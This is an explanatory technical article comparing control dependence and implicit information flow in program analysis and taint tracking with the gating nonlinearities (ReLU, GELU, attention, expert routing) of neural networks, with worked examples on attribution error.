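# Control Dependence and Implicit Information Flow Compared with Nonlinear Gating in Neural Networks

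## What are control dependence and implicit flow, and what are the gates in a neural network?

Control dependence and implicit flow are concepts from the analysis of computer programs. Data flow, also called explicit flow, occurs when a program computes one value from another, for example by copying it, adding it to something or applying logic to it. Implicit flow occurs when a value determines which other value the program writes but isn't used to compute that other value. It usually arises from control dependence, the relation between a branch and a statement when the branch's outcome decides whether the statement runs. Compiler writers use control dependence to work out which instructions they can safely reorder, and security analysts care about implicit flow because it can leak secrets.

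A typical neural network runs the same sequence of arithmetic on every input, so it has no branches in this sense, but it does have gates. A gate is a quantity, computed from the input, that sets how much of another quantity passes through. Many tools for explaining a network's output trace the quantity that passes through and treat the gates as constants. Program analysts have decades of experience with tools that trace values and ignore the branches that choose between them. How much of that experience applies to neural networks depends on how closely a gate resembles a branch.

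### The copy and the branch

In 2008, *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, illustrated the difference with two true-or-false variables, H, which is secret, and L, which the public can see.

```
L := H

if H then L := true else L := false
```

The copy and the branch both leave L equal to H, but only the copy has H on the right-hand side of an assignment. The branch assigns L one of two constants, which are fixed in the program text and don't depend on the secret.

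The gap is easier to see one level down. A compiler would turn the branch into something like this, in the notation of x86 processors:

```
        cmpl  $0, H      compare H with 0, record the result in the flags
        je    else       if they were equal, jump to "else"
        movl  $1, L      write 1 (true) into L
        jmp   end        skip the other write
else:   movl  $0, L      write 0 (false) into L
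end:    ...
```

The comparison reads H and sets the flags, a register whose bits record facts about the processor's latest result, such as whether it was zero or negative. The conditional jump reads the flags and changes the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The two `movl` instructions take a constant and an address, neither of which was computed from H. A tool that follows only operands will therefore find nothing connecting H to L.

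It may lose H even sooner. In *Dytan* (2007), a framework for tracking data through x86 programs, Clause, Li and Orso work through compiled code of the same shape and point out that the flags register is a hidden operand. Comparisons write it and jumps read it, but its name doesn't appear in the instructions. A tool therefore needs a model of what each instruction does to detect that a comparison passes anything on.

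### Which statements depend on a branch

Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren formally defined control dependence in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (1987). They wanted a single graph that would show a compiler every ordering constraint in a program. They distinguished data dependence, where swapping two statements could make one of them use a wrong value, from control dependence, where a condition determines whether a statement executes.

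To make the control case exact they start from a control flow graph, in which each node is a statement or a condition and each arrow a possible next step, with one START node and one STOP node. Then comes post-dominance. A node W post-dominates a node V if every path from V to STOP, not counting V itself, contains W. In other words, once execution has reached V it cannot finish without passing through W. A node Y is control dependent on a node X when both of these hold:

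1. some path leads from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node strictly between them, and
2. Y does not post-dominate X.

So X must have two exits, one of which always leads to Y while the other may avoid it. In the listing above, X could be the jump and Y the write of 1. A single arrow joins them with nothing in between, so condition 1 holds. The other arm of the branch reaches the end without that write, so condition 2 holds too. Both conditions also hold for the write of 0. But every path from the jump passes through the instruction at `end`, so that instruction post-dominates the jump, condition 2 fails, and the instruction does not depend on the branch.

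This definition of post-dominance does not count the starting node as part of the path, so no node post-dominates itself. A loop's test can therefore be control dependent on itself, which is correct because its outcome determines whether it runs again. In other papers, every node post-dominates itself, so formulas may need adjusting when moved from one paper to another.

*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) uses the region that a branch governs to let a compiler reject programs that could leak secrets. The region runs from the branch to its immediate post-dominator, which is the closest block that lies on every path from the branch to the program's exit. The paper calls this block the immediate forward dominator. Whatever executes after the paths split and before they rejoin there is influenced by the branch. This remains the standard scope.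 *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (2026), which checks code in LLVM's intermediate language, gives each block a label for the conditions that led there and drops the label at the immediate post-dominator.

The standard scope can be much larger than the indented lines under an `if`. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) gives a short Java method that copies text, replaces each plus sign with a space, and throws an exception if it finds a literal space in the input. The exception adds a path from inside the loop directly to the method's exit, so the exit becomes the first point that all paths share. If the input is "Hello+World" and only the plus sign's branch can exert influence, the standard rule makes every letter of "World" depend on the plus sign, although a programmer reading the method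 would say they don't.

### Narrow and broad definitions of implicit flow

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) distinguishes explicit from implicit flow using the example `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts out nonzero. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment did not run, because an unchanged b shows that a was nonzero. Denning therefore defines implicit flow as the result of executing, or not executing, a statement that would cause an explicit flow, when an expression's value decides whether the statement runs. Under this narrow definition, only control structures produce implicit flows.

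Hough and Bell use a broader definition, in which an implicit flow is any case where the source's value *selects* the target's value. This includes array lookups and pointers as well as branches. Suppose a two-entry table holds false at position 0 and true at position 1, and the program runs `L := table[H]`. This is a third way of setting L equal to H. It has no branch, so it contains no implicit flow under the narrow definition. But the program doesn't compute L from H either. It fetches a constant from the position given by H.

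Analysts treat this case differently. Denning and Denning treat the subscript as one more operand, so a value read from an array takes on the secrecy of both the index and the array. They also check writes, because after `a[i] := 1` on an array full of zeros, anyone can recover i by finding the nonzero entry. Many attack detectors ignore the index and track only the contents of the cell. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (2010), show that both policies have problems. If a detector tracks only contents, an attacker can steer a program undetected by choosing which harmless entry it loads. If it also tracks addresses, it raises false alarms on legitimate programs. For example, the network monitor tcpdump uses the first byte of each packet to look up the right printing routine, so every non-trivial run would set off an alarm.

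For neural networks the choice of definition matters a good deal. A network without branches can have implicit flows only in the broad sense.

### Taint tracking, and the label that goes missing

Taint tracking labels chosen data in a running program and passes the labels on to whatever the data influences. Its rules usually run operation by operation. A constant has no label. A copy has the label of the original. The result of an addition has the labels of both operands. A listing of Hough and Bell's is enough to show the method working and then failing:

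```
1  x = 4          (label X)
2  y = 8          (label Y)
3  z = x + y
4  q = 0
5  if (y == 8)
6      q = 1
```

| Line | What happens | Labels from data flow alone | Labels when branches count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x becomes 4 | x: X | x: X |
| 2 | y becomes 8 | y: Y | y: Y |
| 3 | z becomes 12 | z: X and Y | z: X and Y |
| 4 | q becomes 0 | q: none | q: none |
| 5 | the test succeeds | no variable changes | hold Y until the paths rejoin |
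| 6 | q becomes 1 | q: none | q: Y |

q ends up as 1 because y was 8. A data-flow tracker gives q no label, because the code assigns it only a constant.

Denning credits the repair in the right-hand column to Fenton, who designed an abstract machine in which the program counter has a security label. When the machine enters a conditional, it saves the counter's current label on a stack and adds the condition's label to the counter's. When it leaves, it restores the saved label. Dytan, a tool by Clause and colleagues, does much the same for real programs. When execution reaches a branch, Dytan stores the labels of the branch's operands, then adds them to everything the program writes until execution reaches the branch's immediate post-dominator.

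That still misses information revealed when the branch is not taken. If y is 7 in the listing, the test fails, line 6 never runs, and q keeps its earlier value of 0. An observer who sees the 0 can tell that y was not 8, but the program wrote nothing inside the branch, so there was nothing to label. Clause and colleagues fix this by inserting a dummy assignment, in effect `q = q`, on the empty side of the branch, which requires knowing what the other side would have written. Schwartz and colleagues conclude more generally that a tracker cannot work out control dependence from a single run, because control dependence involves several paths and a run takes only one. Tools that handle branches therefore analyse the program text as well, or use rules of thumb.

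Two kinds of error result. Under-tainting misses a real influence, as with the unlabelled q. Over-tainting reports an influence that is absent or of no use to the analyst, as with the letters of "World". Many reported influences are real in a strict sense but useless. Hough and Bell cite a tool for diagnosing configuration errors that reported almost every configuration setting as a cause once its developers switched on strict control dependence. In another case, a debugging tool marked nearly all of a program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant to one failure.

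Hough and Bell attribute over-tainting to the fact that control flows depend on code that did not execute, whereas data flows depend only on what happened in a run. Someone debugging a particular failure usually wants to know what happened in that run. Hough and Bell reject the explanation that branches transmit very little information, because the statement `y = x % 2` also transmits only one bit of x, and nobody objects when a tracker reports it. Narrower rules for tracking branches reduce over-tainting but miss more real flows.

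### How much leaks through branches

King and colleagues measured both errors on real code. They took six Java security functions, three of them login methods from an SSH library (SSH is the usual protocol for remote access to computers) and three of them routines from a cryptography library. They labelled passwords, keys and similar data as secret and the output channels as public. Then they ran JLift, a checker that raises an alarm wherever someone watching a public channel could infer a secret. Such a checker treats any write to a public variable inside a branch on a secret as a violation. They reviewed the alarms by hand and counted an alarm as true if they could confirm that the program could take the flagged path.

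| Function | Alarms | Explicit | Implicit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password login | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Keyboard-interactive login | 23 | 0 | 23 | 19 |
| Public-key login | 170 | 0 | 170 | 111 |
| RSA encryption | 218 | 3 | 215 | 186 |
| MD5 hashing | 209 | 4 | 205 | 199 |
| DES encryption | 260 | 10 | 250 | 207 |
| Total | 887 | 17 | 870 | 725 |

Of the 887 alarms, 162 were true, and 145 of those were implicit flows. A checker restricted to explicit flows would have raised 17 alarms, all of them correct, and missed 89 percent of the leaks. It would have raised no alarms on the login code, which had 67 true leaks. In login code, the server checks a secret, branches on the result and sends back one of a few fixed replies. The choice of reply reveals part of the secret, even though the secret itself is never sent.

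All 725 false alarms (last column) were implicit flows, five for every true implicit leak. Most came from exceptions, which people don't usually think of as branches. Almost any line of Java can throw an exception, for instance by using a null reference, and an uncaught exception visibly ends the program. After a branch on a secret, the checker must treat each such line as a possible leak unless it can prove that the line will not fail. Five kinds of unchecked exception accounted for 757 alarms, of which 706 were false. Of the 46 implicit alarms unrelated to exceptions, only 14 were false. Many of the false alarms therefore arose because the checker was poor at ruling out impossible paths, and better analysis could reduce them. King and colleagues suggest that developers look at explicit flows first, then at implicit flows from ordinary branches, and leave exceptions for last.

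The 89 percent figure may not generalize far beyond this setting. The team picked password checking and encryption because such code is known to leak through branches, and describes the choice as a best case for finding such leaks. A leak also counted as "true" if the flow could occur, even if it did little harm. For example, some true leaks were nearly harmless, such as an output buffer whose size depended on the size of the input.

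A later study of different programs reached the opposite conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) examined 56 programs with known security problems and found that explicit flows were enough to detect most of the problems. To detect some privacy leaks in browser code, such as scripts that identify a visitor's machine, the tracker also had to follow branches that the program took. Following branches that the program did not take exposed no further problems. Counting implicit flows increased the spread of labels by more than 40 percent, and ignoring them cut the number of operations to track by a factor of 2.5.

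The two results are compatible. Most of the JavaScript programs had flaws such as code injection, in which the attacker's text must be copied to the place where it does damage. In a login routine, the sensitive information is the decision whether to let the user in. A data-flow tool follows copying, so it misses more when the question is about a program's decision than when it is about the content of the data.

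Current tools mostly track content. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (Su, Navas and Gurfinkel, 2026) presents an analysis of C programs whose rules follow explicit dependencies, and a condition adds no label to what the code under it writes. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for JavaScript and Python, removes the label from the result of testing whether a piece of text starts with given characters. The result depends on the text but contains none of it. The JavaScript tool still found 95.5 percent of 493 known vulnerabilities of the kind where content is what matters.

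### The parts of a neural network

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. The layers' contributions to the stream form a plain sum, so tracing influence would be easy if the model did nothing but add.

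The first complication is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the total *z* through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Another is GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), a smooth relative. Both have the form of a quantity times a gate:

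ReLU(*z*) = *z* × (1 if *z* > 0, else 0)

GELU(*z*) = *z* × Φ(*z*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. ReLU's gate is either open or shut, while GELU's opens gradually as *z* increases, letting through about 16 percent at *z* = −1, about 84 percent at *z* = 1, and more than 99 percent at *z* = 3. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of many such neurons side by side, followed by a table of weights that converts their outputs into what the layer adds to the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which the gate is a separate factor with its own weights.

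MLP layers work on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. For the position it is updating, a head assigns to every position it can read from an attention score, a number that measures how well the two match. A function named softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

weight of position *j* = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

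Each position also supplies a value, a vector computed from its own residual stream. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a head reads from two positions whose values are the single numbers 5 and −5, with scores 2 and 0. The weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is about 3.8. Swapping the two scores changes the output to about −3.8, although neither value has changed. The part of the head that produces the scores is the QK circuit (for query and key, the two vectors that the head compares), and the part that determines what it copies is the OV circuit (for output and value).

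The divisor in normalization is also a gate, though it is easier to overlook because few people would think of it as a condition. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall magnitude to bring it to a standard size. Some versions first subtract the average. The divisor depends on every number in the vector, so a large contribution from one component shrinks the share of all the others in the next layer's input.

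Researchers who study these models use "feature" to mean a direction in the residual stream, or a learned unit, that responds to a recognizable property of the text, such as its being in French. They tend to work with features rather than single neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Attribution means dividing the credit for an output among inputs or internal components. In a formula such as *y* = 3*a* + 2*b*, *a* clearly contributes 3*a* and *b* contributes 2*b*. In *y* = *g* × *v*, where *g* is a gate and *v* is the quantity passing through it, the credit can be divided in more than one way. We can give all of it to *v* and treat *g* as a constant, like the 3 in the first formula, or we can give *g* a share and trace that share back to whatever determined *g*.

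Ablation is an intervention, not a way of dividing credit. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, then runs the model again and records how the result changes. The model recomputes everything downstream of that component, including the gates.

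## How can a network without branches contain a condition?

Compilers often remove a branch from a program while keeping its condition. This technique, called if-conversion, rewrites the branch as straight-line code that looks much like the arithmetic in a neural network.

Suppose a program sets y to a if some test succeeds and to b if it fails. Let p be 1 if the test succeeds and 0 if it fails. The program can then do without the jump and compute

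y = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The product with the zero in it drops out, so y equals a or b as before. But p is now an operand, so the control dependence on the test has become a data dependence. In the earlier example of a secret H and a public L, with true as 1 and false as 0, the branch `if H then L := true else L := false` becomes L = H × 1 + (1 − H) × 0, which simplifies to L = H. If-conversion has turned the branch into a copy, so a tool that follows only operands will now connect H to L.

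### Why compilers convert branches

In *Conversion of control dependence to data dependence* (1983), Allen, Kennedy, Porterfield and Warren described a systematic method for removing jumps from a program. They were working on PFC, an experimental program at Rice University that rewrote Fortran for vector machines, which apply one operation to many array elements at once. PFC used data dependences to decide which rewrites were safe, and control dependences did not fit into its analysis. Their method therefore gives each statement affected by a jump a logical variable as an extra input, which controls whether the statement takes effect.

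Kennedy and McKinley, in *Loop Distribution with Arbitrary Control Flow*, give a small example, the body of a loop over I:

```
Before                        After

IF (A(I).EQ.0) THEN           P(I) = A(I).EQ.0
  A(I) = B(I) + C             IF (P(I)) A(I) = B(I) + C
  D(I) = A(I-1)*E             IF (P(I)) D(I) = A(I-1)*E
ENDIF
```

Splitting this loop into two, one for each assignment, would let each run in parallel. The compiler can't simply repeat the test in both loops, because the first assignment overwrites the A(I) that the test reads. Storing the test results in P solves this problem. However, the stored results take up space, and if the compiler fails to vectorize the loop, it will have difficulty recovering efficient branching code.

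Everyday compiled programs contain converted conditions too, as conditional moves. *A Comparison of Full and Partial Predicated Execution Support for ILP Processors* (Mahlke, Hank and colleagues, 1995) describes this instruction, which copies a source into a destination if a condition is true and otherwise leaves the destination unchanged. To convert a larger branch, the compiler computes results unconditionally in temporary locations, then uses conditional moves to keep the ones it needs. This is done for speed, because a processor predicts which way each branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. Mahlke and colleagues found that conditional moves improved performance by an average of 33 percent for a processor that can start eight instructions at once.

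Compilers sometimes turn conditional moves back into branches. LLVM does this in *X86CmovConversion.cpp* when it estimates that a branch would be faster. For most conditional moves, the condition must take longer to compute than the two candidate values do on average, by at least a quarter of the time lost to a wrong branch prediction. The same line of source code can therefore compile to a jump or a move, depending on estimated timing.

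If-conversion works only on forward jumps, so a loop still needs a branch to get back to the top, as the University of Michigan's compilers lecture *If-conversion* (2025) points out. A language model has a loop like this, but it runs in ordinary program code outside the network. That code adds each new token to the text, runs the network again, and stops when the model produces an end marker. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, goes through the layers in a fixed order.

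### Whether a flow is implicit depends on the representation

If-conversion turns the implicit flow from H to L into a data flow, but H influences L just as much as before. Whether a flow is implicit therefore depends on how the program is written and can change from one level of description to the next.

In circuits, the distinction between control and data almost disappears. *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* (Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues, 2009) examines the multiplexer, a circuit with two data inputs and a select line that determines which of them reaches the output. The select line is an input wire like the other two. Under the paper's tracking rule, an untrusted select line makes the output untrusted unless both data inputs are trusted and equal, in which case the selection doesn't affect the output. This rule is more precise than marking the output untrusted whenever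 any input is untrusted. Tiwari and colleagues also built a processor with no conditional jumps, in which instructions carry conditions as operands. They added circuits that track every flow of untrusted data, which made the processor 70 percent larger.

An analyst can get a similar effect without changing the program. The tool in *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) inserts a fictitious use of the condition at each assignment that depends on a branch, so its ordinary data-flow rules also track the dependence on the condition. Some compilers use a representation called Gated Static Single Assignment, which Herklotz, Demange and Blazy define formally in *Mechanised Semantics for Gated Static Single Assignment* (2023). Its constructs, which compiler writers also call gates, record extra data dependencies where values from different paths meet, so that a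 compiler can treat the program as a data-flow graph.

Making the condition an operand doesn't guarantee that a tool will track it. Chua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *One Engine To Serve ’em All*, built a taint tracker that learns its rules by flipping input bits and watching which output bits change. By that test, the condition of a conditional move influences the result. But their policy passes on labels only from the value moved, which they describe as standard practice for avoiding over-tainting. *libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) drops the label one step earlier. x86 processors have instructions that store the outcome of a comparison as a 0 or a 1, which is the p in the formula, and libdft always clears the label on that result. It can then track the arithmetic correctly and still miss the condition, because it treats p as a constant.

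A neural network's forward pass is already in converted form. The network multiplies or, in normalization, divides by its gates, so every gate is an operand and every influence is a data flow. Even when a language model first looks up a stored vector for each token, the lookup is equivalent to a weighted sum of all the rows in the table, with weight 1 on one row and 0 on the others. An implicit flow reappears only when the analyst treats a gate as a constant, as Chua and colleagues' policy does with the condition of a conditional move.

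Labelling every operand would restore the missing influence, but the labels would be of little use because nearly every number would end up with nearly every label. Almost everything in a network feeds into almost everything that comes later. Researchers need to know how large an influence is, so they usually start with derivatives.

### The value term and the gate term

Write a gated unit as

y = g(c) × v

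where v is the quantity passing through, g is the gate, and c is whatever the gate depends on. Suppose v changes by a small amount dv and c by a small amount dc. The gate then changes by dg = g′(c) × dc, where g′(c) is the slope of the gate at c. Multiplying out the new output gives

(g + dg) × (v + dv) = g × v + g × dv + v × dg + dg × dv

The first product on the right is the old output. The last is the product of two small changes, which becomes negligible as they shrink. That leaves

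dy = g(c) × dv + v × g′(c) × dc

The first part, g(c) × dv, is the value term, which gives the change in what passes. The second, v × g′(c) × dc, is the gate term, which gives the change in how much passes. An analyst freezes a gate by holding it at the value it took on the input being explained. This keeps the value term and removes the gate term.

For example, let the gate be the logistic function, g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−c), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At c = 0, its value is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. Let v be 4, so y = v × g(c) = 2, and let some input raise both v and c by 0.1. The value term is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the gate term is 4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.1. Their sum is 0.15, close to the true change of about 0.152. An analyst who holds the gate fixed would calculate only the value term, 0.05, which is about a third of the true change.

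Now let c be 10. The gate is almost fully open and its slope is about 0.00005, so the gate term for the same 0.1 step is about 0.00002. The gate is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input have almost no effect on its output. But if c fell from 10 to −10, y would drop from about 4 to about 0. An analyst who keeps the gate term can therefore still miss an important gate, because the term describes small changes around the current input and a saturated gate matters mostly for large ones.

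The if-converted branch splits in the same way:

dy = p × da + (1 − p) × db + (a − b) × dp

Here the value term has two pieces, one for each alternative, and the gate term depends on the difference between the alternatives. If a and b are equal, changing p does not affect the output, which is the exception in Tiwari and colleagues' rule for the multiplexer. The gated unit g × v is the special case in which b is zero, a choice between v and zero. When p is frozen at 1, b has no effect on the output, but an analyst still needs to know b to determine how much the condition mattered.

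### Derivatives of programs that branch

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives of computer programs by applying the chain rule to each operation. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives when training a neural network, is a special case. In *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*, Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023) stress that the method differentiates only the operations on the branch the program takes. In their example, a function returns x, except that a shortcut returns the constant 0 when x is 0. The shortcut doesn't change the output, but at x = 0 automatic differentiation gives a slope of 0 instead of 1 because it differentiates only the constant. A data-flow tracker misses the effect of a branch condition in much the same way.

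That error affects a single point, but the error is much more widespread for the step function, "1 if x is positive, else 0". Its derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. If x rises from −1 to 2, adding up the derivative predicts no change, but the output goes from 0 to 1. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) notes that averaging the derivative over many sample points doesn't help, since the average of zeros is zero. If-conversion doesn't help either. It makes p an operand, but p is a step function of whatever the program tested, so g′(c) is zero and the gate term vanishes even when nobody has frozen anything.

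The function "x if x is positive, else 0" contains the same test, but its output is continuous, so its derivative accounts for the whole change in output. The derivative is 0 below zero and 1 above, and integrating it from −1 to 2 gives 2, which is the change in the output. The gate opens at x = 0, where the value passing through it is also 0, so opening it doesn't change the output. This works only because x is both the condition and the value. In "v if c is positive, else 0", where c and v are separate, the output jumps by v when c crosses zero, and the derivative with respect to c is zero on both sides of the jump.

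One remedy is to smooth the condition. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger build on a technique called smooth interpretation, which replaces each input with a bell curve centred on its value, runs both sides of a branch, and weights them by how likely each is. This is in effect the if-conversion formula with a p between 0 and 1. For the step function, with a standard bell curve centred on x, the smoothed output is the probability that a draw from the curve is positive, which is Φ(x), the gate in GELU. Smoothing helps methods that adjust a program's parameters by following the derivative, because they can't make progress where the derivative is zero. However, the derivative they then follow is that of the smoothed program, which is a different function from the original.

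### Four tests for calling a gate a branch

Since a network has no jumps, calling one of its gates a branch has to mean that the gate behaves like one. Four tests make the comparison more exact:

1. One quantity selects or scales another.
2. The response is close to two-valued, so that the gate is nearly always almost open or almost shut.
3. The alternatives exclude each other, so that choosing one rules out the rest.
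4. The machine does not compute the side it didn't select.

| Test | Compiled branch | Conditional move | Gate in a dense network | Mixture-of-experts routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects or scales | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nearly two-valued | yes | yes | depends on the gate and the input | yes, for which experts run |
| Alternatives exclude each other | yes | yes | depends on the gate and the input | partly, since several experts may run |
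| Unselected side not computed | yes | no | no | yes |

Every gate passes the first test by definition, so we learn little from a pass. The second test matters because a gate that is usually half open is better described as a volume control. The third distinguishes an `if` with an `else` from a set of independent switches, any number of which can be on at once.

The fourth test is about work saved, and a dense network, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, fails it by construction. It computes the total for a ReLU neuron even if the gate then sets that total to zero, and it computes the value at every position an attention head can read from, however small the attention weight. Conditional moves fail for the same reason. Two machines can produce identical outputs and still differ on this test. Mahlke and colleagues describe how a processor can cancel an instruction whose condition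 is false either by running it and discarding the result or by never starting it.

Failing the fourth test is an advantage for an analyst. A single run of a branching program doesn't show what the untaken branch would have written, but a dense network computes the value that a shut gate blocks in the same forward pass. The analyst needs another run only to find out how later layers would have responded if the gate had let that value through.

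Mixture-of-experts models pass the fourth test. Such a model replaces an MLP layer with many smaller or parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. In the usual design, only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted according to the scores. The weights on the chosen experts change smoothly, so they have a gate term in the ordinary sense. A small change in a score usually leaves the choice of experts as it is, but at a threshold one expert replaces another and the output can jump. The derivative misses this jump, as it does the one in the step function. To measure it, an analyst would have to run the rejected expert, because the model didn't compute that expert's output.

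## Does a ReLU or GELU threshold act as a branch?

A ReLU neuron computes a total z and outputs what `if z > 0 then z else 0` would return. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write this output as z times a gate that is 1 or 0, which is a branch in if-converted form. In a ReLU, z is both the condition and the value, whereas in most programs these are different quantities, such as the result of a password check and the text of a reply.

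### When the condition is also the data

A ReLU's output is continuous because its gate opens where z is 0. The gate is a step function, so the gate term of the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, leaving only the value term. Freezing the gate therefore doesn't change the derivative away from the threshold.

Holding a ReLU's gate fixed predicts the change in output correctly only when the input z stays on the same side of zero. If z falls from 2 to −1 and the gate is held open, the predicted output falls by 3, but the real output falls by only 2 because it stops at zero. If z rises from −1 to 2 and the gate is held shut, the predicted change is 0, but the real change is 2. Whenever z crosses zero, the size of the error equals the distance from zero to z's new value.

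Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated the condition from the value by building two networks, one to compute the gates and one to compute the values. With hard gates, no derivative reached the gating network, so it couldn't learn. To train that network, they replaced the hard gate with a logistic curve.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

The activation pattern of a ReLU network records which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. It corresponds to the list of branches that a program took in one run. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define an activation region as the set of all inputs that share a pattern. Within one region every gate is fixed at 0 or 1, so the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and its output is a single linear function of the input.

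Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write this formula out. For a network with two hidden layers it is

output = W₂ D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀ x + constant

where x is the input, each W is a table of weights, and each D is a table with that layer's zeros and ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula is exact, not an approximation, for every input in the region.

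The toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers, the first with two neurons and the second with four. One first-layer neuron is on when x₂ exceeds x₁, and the other is on when x₁ + x₂ is positive, so together they divide the square of possible inputs into four parts. The second layer divides the part where both first-layer neurons are on into 11 regions and each part where only one is on into five, but leaves the part where both are off whole. The total is 22 regions, although six neurons have 64 conceivable on/off combinations.

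The missing combinations are impossible because the gates depend on one another. Suppose only the first of the two first-layer neurons is on, with output a. The four second-layer neurons then compute a − 0.3, a/2 − 0.3, a/3 − 0.3 and a/4 − 0.3, so they turn on in order as a passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. No input in this region can turn on the last two while the first two stay off.

A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network's slope doesn't change abruptly. It can differ from an activation region because, as Hanin and Rolnick point out, crossing from one activation region to the next usually changes the linear formula but doesn't have to. If every neuron in some layer is off, for example, the output is constant, and neurons in earlier layers can switch on and off without affecting it, like a branch whose two sides write the same value.

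The number of patterns a network could in principle produce grows exponentially with its depth. Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer in practice. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted the patterns that occurred on a plane through the origin and two training images. The count started at roughly half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 patterns, compared with more than a billion billion possible on/off combinations. They explain that a network can have many patterns only if its neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes. Random starting weights rarely produce this behavior, and training rarely adds it.

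However, "few" applies only to a slice of this kind. The bound on the average number of regions grows with the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound allows every on/off combination. Nobody could explain an image classifier or a language model by listing all its linear formulas, so analysts use the formula for the input at hand. Like automatic differentiation, that formula describes only the path the network took.

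### "Pass v if c" with a single ReLU

A small example shows what the local formula leaves out. Let c be 0 or 1, let v be a number between 0 and 10, and let

y = ReLU(v + 10c − 10)

If c is 1, the 10s cancel and y = v. If c is 0, the total is v − 10, which is never positive, so y = 0. The neuron therefore carries out the instruction "pass v if c". With v = 3, the local linear formula makes these predictions about changing c:

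| Starting point | Total before ReLU | Output | Change | Predicted effect on y | Real effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 3 | 3 | remove c | −10 | −3 |
| c = 0 | −7 | 0 | add c | 0 | +3 |

At c = 1 the gate is open and the formula is y = v + 10c − 10, where c has a coefficient of 10. By this formula, removing c should lower y by 10, from 3 to −7. A ReLU can't output a negative number, so y actually falls by 3, to 0. At c = 0 the gate is shut and the formula is y = 0, in which c has no effect. In taint-tracking terms, an analyst who relies on these formulas overstates c's real influence in the first case and misses it in the second.

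The coefficient of 10 sets how far the ReLU's input falls below zero when c = 0, and doesn't measure how much c matters. Any constant large enough to shut the gate would work. ReLU(v + 100c − 100) gives the same output for every permitted v and c, but the predicted drop in y from removing c rises to 100, while the actual drop is still 3. The formula is right about v at c = 1, where v has a coefficient of 1 and setting v to zero reduces y by 3.

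Because the output is continuous, adding up its slope between the two settings gives the correct answer. As c falls from 1, y drops at a rate of 10 until c reaches 0.7, where the total hits zero. Below 0.7, y stays at zero. The real loss is therefore 10 × 0.3 = 3. The error in the table comes from assuming that the slope at one end holds along the whole path.

### GELU and a slope with the wrong sign

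Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a random branch. A neuron passes its summed input x unchanged with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs 0, so its average output is x × Φ(x), which is GELU. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) describes this branch as a random threshold, where x passes if it exceeds a number drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the threshold is instead drawn uniformly from a fixed interval, the gate (the probability that x passes) is exactly 0 below the interval, rises linearly within it, and is exactly 1 above it, whereas GELU's gate is never exactly 0 or 1.

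The gate term therefore doesn't vanish as it does for ReLU. The slope of GELU is

Φ(x) + x × φ(x)

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, which is also the slope of Φ. Freezing the gate keeps Φ(x) and drops x × φ(x).

| x | Slope with frozen gate, Φ(x) | Gate term, x × φ(x) | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | −0.013 | −0.012 |
| −2 | 0.023 | −0.108 | −0.085 |
| −1 | 0.159 | −0.242 | −0.083 |
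| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.242 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.108 | 1.085 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.013 | 1.012 |

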